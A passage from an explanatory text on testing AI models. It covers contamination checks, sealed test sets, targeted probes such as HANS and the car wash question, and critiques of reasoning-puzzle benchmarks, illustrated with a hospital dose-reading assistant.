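But leaving out a category doesn't guarantee that the test items are unlike everything in training. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests on models that predict the properties of materials. For each test, they removed every compound containing a given element, or every crystal with a given symmetry, from the training data and tested the model on those. Their main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In one database, their best model scored above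 0.95 for 85% of the missing elements, and a much simpler model did so for 68%.

Most of these tests needed only *interpolation*, filling in between known cases. Bromine sits between chlorine and iodine in the periodic table, so a model that represents elements by their chemical properties can use what it learnt from the neighbours. The researchers reduced the model's representation of each material to a point on a two-dimensional map and checked whether training materials were dense around it. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the test compounds fell in well-covered regions, but when they left out oxygen, 87% fell outside them, and R² for those compounds was close to 0. In a test on compounds with five or more elements, which other researchers had offered as evidence of an emergent ability, 92% of the compounds fell in well-covered regions.

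The difference also affects whether more training data helps. With hydrogen left out, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times larger, even as predictions for familiar materials improved. The map is only a rough guide, since some compounds in dense regions still had large errors, but it suggests asking whether a left-out hospital's letters are really unfamiliar to the company's model. If the hospital uses the same letter-writing software as the others, its letters may differ from theirs in little more than the letterhead.

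Testers can also split data by how unusual each item is. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each input in a dataset. The least likely inputs go in the test set and the rest are used for training, which makes a *likelihood split*. On a task that turns questions into database queries, the model T5-base had an accuracy of 78.6% on a random split and 66.0% on the likelihood split. Part of this drop came from length, because longer questions are less likely. When Godbole and Jia controlled for length, accuracy was 71.3%. They note that none of their test items are truly out-of-distribution, since people collected them all in the same way. A likelihood split tests rare inputs from a familiar source, such as a letter with an unusual tapering schedule from a development hospital.

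All these splits require control of the training data, because the tester has to remove the test material and retrain the model. The company can do that for fine-tuning but not for pretraining, so a letter format it leaves out of fine-tuning may still be common in the pretraining text. The retrained model also differs from the one on sale. Testing it measures how well the company's method of building assistants works for a new hospital, which is useful before release but doesn't replace a test of the finished product.

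### Building inputs unlike anything on the web

Testers who can't remove familiar inputs can try to invent unfamiliar ones. For years researchers tested image models on ImageNet-C, a 2019 set of photographs degraded by blur, noise and similar faults. These faults were new to models trained on ImageNet, but the large web datasets used to train newer models contain many blurry photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

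The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that its images are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C. First, the researchers easily found examples of ImageNet-C's distortions by searching LAION for their names. Second, a measure of distance between sets of image features put LAION-C at about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Third, models scored much lower on LAION-C. The scores are the weakest evidence, because a test built to be hard will produce low scores whether or not its images are unfamiliar. The researchers chose distortions that models found challenging and set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard model could do no better than guess.

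Strange inputs may also lack the information needed to find the right answer. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned a model on other images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on pictures covered with stickers, so the images still held usable information. Nineteen people also classified distorted images in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three. For invented letters, the corresponding check is whether pharmacists can read the dose.

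Testing the dose reader on the equivalent of a sticker-covered photograph would be of little use. The company could write letters that resemble nothing on the web, but no hospital would send them, so errors on them wouldn't count towards the 1%.

### Using newer items

An item written after the developers stopped collecting training data can't be in that data. This check works even if the data are secret, provided the tester knows the cut-off date. The stated date can be too early, because developers may continue to train a model on newer material after pretraining. An assistant with web access may also find published items while taking the test.

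A test item can be new and still be familiar to the model. A letter written this morning from a ten-year-old template is very familiar apart from the patient's details. But real change over time can also reduce a model's performance more than the changes testers think of. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the 2018 version of a materials database did far worse on compounds added by 2021, even though models usually performed well when researchers removed a single element. The newer compounds may have been less familiar, harder to predict, or both, and the dates alone can't show which.

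A *parallel test set* is meant to control for difficulty. The tester writes new items that match an existing test as closely as possible, then compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the sets are equally hard, a lower score on the new one suggests that the model had memorised some of the old one. Researchers had tried this for photographs with ImageNetV2, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues did it for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

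GSM1k is a new set of 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. The writers saw examples from GSM8k and aimed for a given number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

They then checked the match in several ways:

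- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.
- Two older language models, trained before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both. This is weaker evidence, because models of that generation could solve few problems of either kind.

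The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, as memorisation would predict. The correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation was probably only part of the explanation. Contaminated models could still solve new arithmetic problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

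Small gaps could be due to chance in a comparison of this size. For a model that gets 80% right, the GSM1k score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points at 95% confidence, before allowing for error in the other score. A parallel set also doesn't address domain contamination, because its writers deliberately imitate the old items, and it stays new only until someone trains a model on it. To test commercial models, the researchers had to send the problems to the companies that run them, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

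### Testing for recall

A tester without access to the training data can try to get the model to reproduce test items from memory. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it published in August 2024. Each problem describes a fault in a public software project, and the model writes a fix that must pass a set of hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that leading models had memorised some of the solutions and that many of the hidden tests were faulty. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

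To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per problem to draw out details. One model judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. All three of the questioned models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. When given only a problem's identifier, Gemini produced the fix with the correct line numbers.

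Such tests have to separate memory from skill. In one example, GPT-5.2 received a hint that the program shouldn't query a database when the username is missing. A good programmer could write most of the fix from that hint alone. GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, as the original fix did, which is better evidence of memory. For the dose reader, a tester could give the model the first half of a letter and ask for the rest. The model could supply the usual dose of paracetamol without having seen the letter, but supplying the date of the patient's next appointment would be hard to explain without memory. Repeating the test with letters the model can't have seen would show how often it succeeds by guessing.

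A model that fails to recall an item may still have trained on it and do better because of it. If the model does recall a few items, the tester still can't tell from this how much contamination has raised the overall score. OpenAI gave no corrected score for SWE-bench Verified.

The faulty tests made the contamination worse. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't request. The flawed problems make up 16% of the whole set. If a model can't pass them without information missing from the description, the highest score it can reach by skill is about 84%, and the best reported score was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model raises its score mainly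 by recalling what the tests require. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled the release notes that introduced a setting the description didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated, but later withdrew that advice as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken too. A tester who replaces a contaminated set therefore has to check the new answers as carefully as the new questions.

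### Keeping the data sealed

The surest way to keep test items out of training data is to never let developers have them. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on sequestered data. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, data providers supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and model providers submit models for NIST to test. NIST acts as a neutral host and scores every model on the same data in the same way.

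The first three tests all combine images with text. They cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons), with 641 trials; checking variations in the human genome, with 10,000; and recognising public safety events, with 3,000. The programme is still small. It started with results from a single model, according to the road map NIST (2026) published at the launch. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks and to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

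A model may already have trained on sealed test data if the data were public before the provider handed them over. Developers can also learn from the scores by submitting successive versions and keeping the best one, which is one reason to hold back a final sealed test until all repairs are done. Even then, the test covers only the data in it, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on AITE tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

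None of the three tests involves discharge letters. The company could get similar protection by asking each hospital to keep its test letters on its own computers and run the assistant there, so that the company sees only the scores until testing is over.

### Grading the evidence

Testers should state how strong their evidence is that the inputs are unfamiliar to the model, and relative to which data. The scale below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and each grade assumes that the tester has also met the weaker ones.

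| Grade | Evidence | What the suite may say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate source | Records show that the test items come from a source that supplied no development data | The items are out-of-distribution relative to the development data. Their relation to the pretraining data is unknown. |
| 2. No contamination found | Recall tests, a parallel set or a search of the available training data found no sign of the items | These checks found no contamination. The suite should name the checks and shouldn't say that the items were absent. |
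| 3. No opportunity for contamination | The items are new since the model's last training, or have been under seal since they were written | Memorised test items can't explain the score. The model may have seen many similar ones. |
| 4. Measured distance | A search of all the training data shows how close the nearest items are | The items are less similar to the training data than a named comparison set, by a named measure. |
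| 5. Whole kind removed | The developers kept this kind of input out of all the training data and checked how well they had done so | The score shows performance on a kind of input missing from training, apart from whatever the filter let through. |

A company that builds on somebody else's pretrained model can rarely get past grade 3, because the higher grades require access to the full training data. Grade 3 is enough for the dose reader. If the hospitals supply letters written after the company has fixed the model version, and keep them sealed until the test, the company can say that its error rate doesn't depend on memorised letters. It should not say that the assistant has never seen similar letters.

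## Building probes that test one hypothesis

Sealed letters can show that the dose reader doesn't depend on memorised answers, but it may still depend on a shortcut, such as reporting the first amount in milligrams after a drug's name. A targeted probe can reveal this before deployment at a hospital that writes the tablet strength before the dose.

### From a suspicion to a test

The tester first states the suspected shortcut precisely enough to work out the answer it would give to any prescription. "The assistant reports the first amount in milligrams" is precise enough, while "the assistant reads carelessly" is too vague to predict a particular answer.

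The tester also writes down rival explanations. If an assistant fails on "methotrexate, four 2.5 mg tablets (10 mg) once weekly", it may be reporting the first amount, or it may get confused whenever a prescription contains two amounts. If it succeeds, it may understand the prescription, or it may be using another shortcut, such as reporting the largest amount or the last amount before the frequency. The test needs prescriptions for which these explanations predict different answers. For every prescription below, the right answer is 10 mg a week.

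| Prescription | First amount | Largest amount | Last amount before the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| methotrexate 10 mg once weekly | 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| methotrexate 10 mg once weekly, as four 2.5 mg tablets | 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| methotrexate, four 2.5 mg tablets (10 mg) once weekly | **2.5 mg** | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| methotrexate 10 mg, as four 2.5 mg tablets, once weekly | 10 mg | 10 mg | **2.5 mg** |
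| methotrexate 10 mg once weekly, reduced from 15 mg | 10 mg | **15 mg** | 10 mg |

Each shortcut fails on exactly one prescription, so the pattern of errors shows which shortcut the assistant is using, if any. A tester who used only the second and third prescriptions would pass an assistant that always reports the largest amount.

The top two rows are controls. If the assistant can't report the dose in "methotrexate 10 mg once weekly", it has a problem with the drug, the schedule or the output format, and its other errors can't show whether it uses a shortcut. The other control contains both amounts, with the dose before the tablets, so a correct answer is evidence against the idea that two amounts confuse the assistant.

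Next, before running the test, the tester decides which results would support the hypothesis. The company might decide to conclude that the assistant uses the first amount if the assistant gets at least 95% of the dose-first prescriptions right, gets fewer than half of the tablets-first ones right, and reports the tablet strength in most of its errors. Without such a rule, the company could interpret a score of 80% on the tablets-first prescriptions as a success or a failure, depending on what it hoped to find.

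Finally, the tester varies one thing at a time. The dose-first and tablets-first versions should name the same drug, dose and schedule and appear in the same letter. If the tablets-first prescriptions came from another hospital's letters, a drop in accuracy might be due to that hospital's abbreviations. The tester then repeats the comparison with many drugs and doses, since any single pair may be unusual.

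### Three heuristics in HANS

The best-known probe of this kind tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Models usually learnt the task from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well on MNLI by using three heuristics, all of which lead to the answer "yes, it follows":

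- *Lexical overlap:* say yes if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This fails on "The nurse called the baker", which doesn't imply "The baker called the nurse".
- *Subsequence:* say yes if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. This fails on "The nurse near the baker slept", which doesn't imply "The baker slept".
- *Constituent:* say yes if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails on "If the baker slept, the nurse left", which doesn't imply "The baker slept".

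There was good reason to suspect that models trained on MNLI would rely on the lexical overlap heuristic. In the training data, 2,158 pairs supported the heuristic and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate shortcut for negation and keep using word overlap for everything else.

The probe, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates in which it leads to the right answer and five in which it leads to the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. A model that uses the heuristics should get nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong. A model that understands the sentences should do well on both, and one that guesses should get about half of each right.

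The researchers used several controls to rule out other explanations. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. For constructions that depend on a particular verb, they used only verbs that appeared in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction. They also made sure that no lexical overlap pair was an example of either narrower heuristic.

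All four models did well on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, which scored 84%. On HANS, the models got almost every pair right when the heuristic gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Averaging the two halves would have hidden this, because a model that always predicts "yes" scores 50% on HANS, the same as one that guesses at random.

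### Ruling out the other explanations

People got most of a sample of the sentences right, which suggests that the models' very low scores weren't simply due to difficulty. The 95 people recruited online got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. The online group did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), while the models got nearly everything wrong when it was no. The models also scored well on MNLI, which they couldn't have done by answering yes to everything.

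BERT got 0% on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, even though earlier research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had information about who did what to whom but that it hadn't learned from MNLI to use this information for inference.

To test this, they retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. All but one of the models then did very well on HANS. The exception couldn't use word order and still failed where word order mattered. So most of the designs could learn the task, but training on MNLI alone hadn't been enough to teach it.

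Retraining can also teach a model the probe's templates instead of the skill, so the researchers withheld some templates from training and tested on those. BERT did well on some of them, such as sentences that begin with an adverb, but got 0% on passive sentences that imply the hypothesis. None of the passives in the extra training data implied it, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating a passive as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

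The detailed HANS results also show that word overlap strongly influenced BERT's answers, but that BERT didn't always follow it. In some false hypotheses, one of two people joined by "and" acted on the other. For example, "The nurse and the baker saw the judge" doesn't imply "The nurse saw the baker". BERT correctly rejected 39% of these hypotheses, and 49% of those that stated a sentence's "if" clause as fact.

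Researchers still use HANS to check whether training has removed a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and then trains a model to rely on them less. A BERT model with ordinary training got 9.5% of the lexical overlap pairs right where the correct answer was no. With the new method it got 54.3%, although this varied widely between training runs. Its score on MNLI's own test data fell from 84.6% to 83.7%, so that test alone would have suggested that the method only did slight harm.

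Newer models can do the MNLI task without being trained on it, but some may still answer without using the full meaning of the sentences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes every noun from the sentences and measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%, compared with 72% for an older model fine-tuned on MNLI. These results at most suggest that the models use shortcuts, because the remaining words can contain legitimate clues to the answer. The scoring method also mattered, because without nouns DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the pairs instead of 38%. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, compared with 49% after correcting for that preference.

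### Later additions to the method

HANS used invented sentences built from templates. In 2020 Gardner, Artzi and colleagues introduced *contrast sets*, which start from items in an existing test. An expert makes a small edit to each item, usually one that changes the right answer, and the model counts as consistent only if it answers every version correctly. Accuracy on the edited items was up to 25% lower than on the originals. For the dose reader, a pharmacist could take a real letter and change "continue" to "stop" beside one medicine. Editing real letters keeps the incidental detail that templates leave out, but each edit takes an expert's time.

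CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published the same year, gave testers a way to plan many probes together. Testers list the abilities a model needs and consider three kinds of test for each one. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as giving the patient a different name. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as doubling the number of tablets, which should double the dose. Invariance tests don't need known answers because they only check whether the model's answer stays the same, so the company could run them on thousands of letters that no pharmacist has checked.

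*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) added a stronger check that the model understands the task. Its *counterfactual tasks* keep the reasoning the same but change an assumption that usually holds. In ordinary arithmetic 15 + 26 is 41, but in base nine, where the digits stop at 8, it is 42. Models did much worse on these tasks than on the usual versions. To check that the models understood the new assumption, the researchers also asked easier questions about it, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (it is 20). If a model can count in base nine but can't add in it, its skill at addition depends partly on base ten.

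GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8k, the school arithmetic set, into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. In another test, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not change the correct answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

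The researchers also pointed to the spread of scores across the 50 versions of the test, but chance accounts for much of a spread like that. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 18 points from best to worst, or less if some questions are nearly certain successes or failures. Testing the same problem with and without the added remark gives better evidence, because only the remark changes.

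### The car wash question

In February 2026 people began sharing a question that many chatbots got wrong. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The chatbots usually recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models on the question, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to the stated distance, which it argues draws attention away from the purpose of the trip. That fits the replies, many of which describe walking 50 metres as quicker and more convenient. But the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, and a single question can't separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the goal.

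Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance instead. They used seven open-weight models, whose published weights let a tester read the exact probability of each answer. For a distance *d*, the score is

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The researchers asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A positive score means the model prefers walking.

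The two explanations predict different curves. If the goal decides the answer, the car wash score should be below zero at every distance. If distance decides it and the goal is just one more influence, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee shop curve, moved down by a roughly constant amount δ:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

All seven models fitted the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves was 0.80 to 0.97, and the goal lowered the score by 2.0 to 10.1. The scores are logarithms, so this multiplied the odds of driving over walking by about 7 to 24,000. Six of the models still gave walking a higher probability than driving on every wording of the question at 100 metres, and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

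The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving on every wording, but its curve also followed the distance. It only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the goal was enough to produce the right answer. A tester who asked only the original question would mistake this for taking the goal into account properly.

Li and colleagues also measured the influence of the distance and the goal by replacing the phrase that stated each one in turn. When they replaced a phrase with one that contradicted it, the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much effect as the goal. With a neutral replacement, the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. Because the ratio depends so much on the replacement text, they rely instead on the curves, which need no replacement.

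### Removing the reason for the right answer

A model can answer the car wash question correctly by always recommending driving. To catch this, the tester needs a partner question that removes the reason to drive, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, about everyday choices with an unstated requirement. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They set the inclusion rules before testing any model on the questions, although they later lowered the required naturalness rating based only on the human ratings.

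The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the action that met the requirement, such as driving. *Selectivity*, the difference between the two rates, would be 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always drives.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
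| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the requirement applied but ranked only fourth in selectivity. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The original kind of failure also persisted. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other requirements. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

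Two further versions of each scenario served as controls. One stated the requirement outright, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry. The other added a remark of similar length about the couch's grey cover. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant remark did, so the gain came from the content of the extra words rather than their presence.

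The partner questions can also show when an apparent fix has failed. In an earlier, larger set of questions, Li and colleagues told models to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering. The share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but on the questions where a hidden requirement applied, it fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from the other questions, and the instruction made the model worse on the ones it was meant to help with.

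The grading also needed a control. When the researchers gave the judge, GPT-5.4, a description of the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied. When it had only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings. If the company uses a model to grade the dose reader, it should therefore not tell the judge which shortcut a prescription is meant to catch.

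### Getting every version right

A probe can also test whether a model succeeds reliably across small changes that shouldn't matter. In November 2026 Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 simple questions in text and images. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models.

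The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). At least three of four people had to answer each original correctly. The benchmark's strict score is the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts in a family, four per question.

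The top five models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least once. Their strict scores averaged 85.8%. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a strict score of 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models had 18.6%.

Faisal reports that the leader's accuracy on single attempts was 97.8%, which is an error rate more than four times what its strict score would imply if attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the strict score would be p¹⁶, so a score of 92.4% would give p = 0.924^(1/16), or about 99.5%.

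The calculation fails because the errors cluster. Suppose a model always fails on 12 of the 544 questions and answers the rest correctly. Its accuracy on single attempts is 532/544, or 97.8%. If the 12 questions fall in 10 families, its strict score is 126/136, or 92.6%. Both scores are very close to the real figures.

| | Accuracy on single attempts | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
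| Independent errors, matched to the strict score | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| Independent errors, matched to single attempts | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| Always fails on 12 questions in 10 families | 97.8% | 92.6% |

The two real figures also show roughly how strong the clustering is. An error rate of 2.2% means an average of 0.35 errors in 16 attempts. Since the model makes at least one error in only 7.6% of sets of 16, those sets average 0.35/0.076, or about 4.6, errors. A variant that fails all four times contributes four errors. If the errors were independent, the sets with any errors would average only about 1.2.

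Asking a model the same question again may not help. A majority vote over three attempts would remove most independent errors, but not the errors the model makes every time. A second model may not help much either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that different language models tended to make the same mistakes on the same everyday reasoning questions. People also tended to repeat their own mistakes when they saw a question again.

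Humanity's First Exam identifies the cause of an error less precisely than HANS does. If a variant changes both the objects and the layout, a failure shows that the model's success was fragile, but not which change caused the failure. Its categories narrow down the cause somewhat. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with those involving text and symbols. The strict score also isn't an error rate for everyday questions, because Google kept only originals that at least one of five models had got wrong.

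### The range a probe covers

A well-controlled probe supports a claim about whether the model depends on a named feature, but only within the range of conditions tested, including the prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) asked the car wash question with an instruction to describe the situation and the task before answering. In one set of 20 trials, the model answered correctly all 17 times it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and incorrectly the three times it described the task in terms of the person.

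A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the surrounding prompt contained only that instruction. With the same instruction inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 trials. The company should therefore probe the dose reader with the exact prompt it will use at the hospitals.

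A negative result applies only to what was tested. If moving the tablet strength in front of the dose makes no difference across 200 pairs of methotrexate prescriptions, the company can report that it found no dependence on that order for methotrexate and state how large an effect it could have missed. It can't conclude that the assistant has no shortcuts, or even that the order is harmless for insulin, which is dosed in units instead of milligrams.

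A positive result is easier to establish but still has limits. Suppose the assistant gets 98% of the dose-first prescriptions right and 61% of the tablets-first ones, and nothing else differs between them. The company knows that the order affects the answer, so it knows what to repair. It doesn't know how many letters at the 40 hospitals will contain a wrong dose, because the tester, not the hospitals, decided how often each order appeared in the test.

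## How scores on targeted probes mislead

The assistant that gets 98% of the dose-first prescriptions and 61% of the tablets-first ones right has an error rate of 20.5% on a probe with equal numbers of each. If only 2% of real prescriptions put the tablets first, and real prescriptions are as hard as the invented ones, its error rate in use would be 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 39%, or about 2.7%. The probe's error rate would be more than seven times higher than that because half its items are of a kind that hospitals rarely write.

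Over-representing hard items makes a model look too fragile. A tester can spot the problem by counting how often the feature occurs in real letters, and can avoid it by reporting error rates on hard and ordinary items separately instead of averaging them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on one set of prompts built around cases that its existing models handled badly. In the system card, a safety report published with the model, it cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

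### Failing for another reason

A probe can also fail a model for a reason it wasn't meant to test. In June 2025 a group at Apple started a long argument about this. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles that come in any size. Two of them became the centre of the dispute:

- *Tower of Hanoi:* move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
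- *River Crossing:* take a number of actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, using a program to check every move. Each model did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size its accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to reason and might be facing a fundamental barrier.

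*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test rather than the models. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the test included some and counted each one as a failure.

Lawsen's other main objection concerned answer length. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, the word pieces that models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). The limit can't explain why most models failed before nine disks, since the moves for eight take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models cut long answers short by choice, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks instead of a list of moves, several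 models did very well in a small number of trials. The program is a standard exercise that a model could have memorised, so these results show that the models could produce the method but not that they could carry it out.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles above five pairs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached any limit on output length. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy.

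### Re-running the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, so the length of a single answer didn't fully explain the failures.

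Results on River Crossing were very different once the impossible puzzles were removed. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has a simple, repetitive solution in which one pair ferries the others across one pair at a time, while the smaller one has very few valid solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

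Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation for the Hanoi collapse. They propose that small errors in the model's attention mechanism build up over a long task until the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the task's length *c*, a noise rate *r*, and the number *q* of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q = 2 it simplifies to

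accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. On a graph, the model seems to lose an ability around length 100, even though the noise rate is constant.

To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, they gave three models a simple rule for choosing every move, so the models didn't have to work out a solution. Accuracy still collapsed, and it followed the formula. The formula also fitted most of their other tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until they told the model which method to use. A good fit shows that a sudden collapse needn't mean that reasoning has failed, though it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause.

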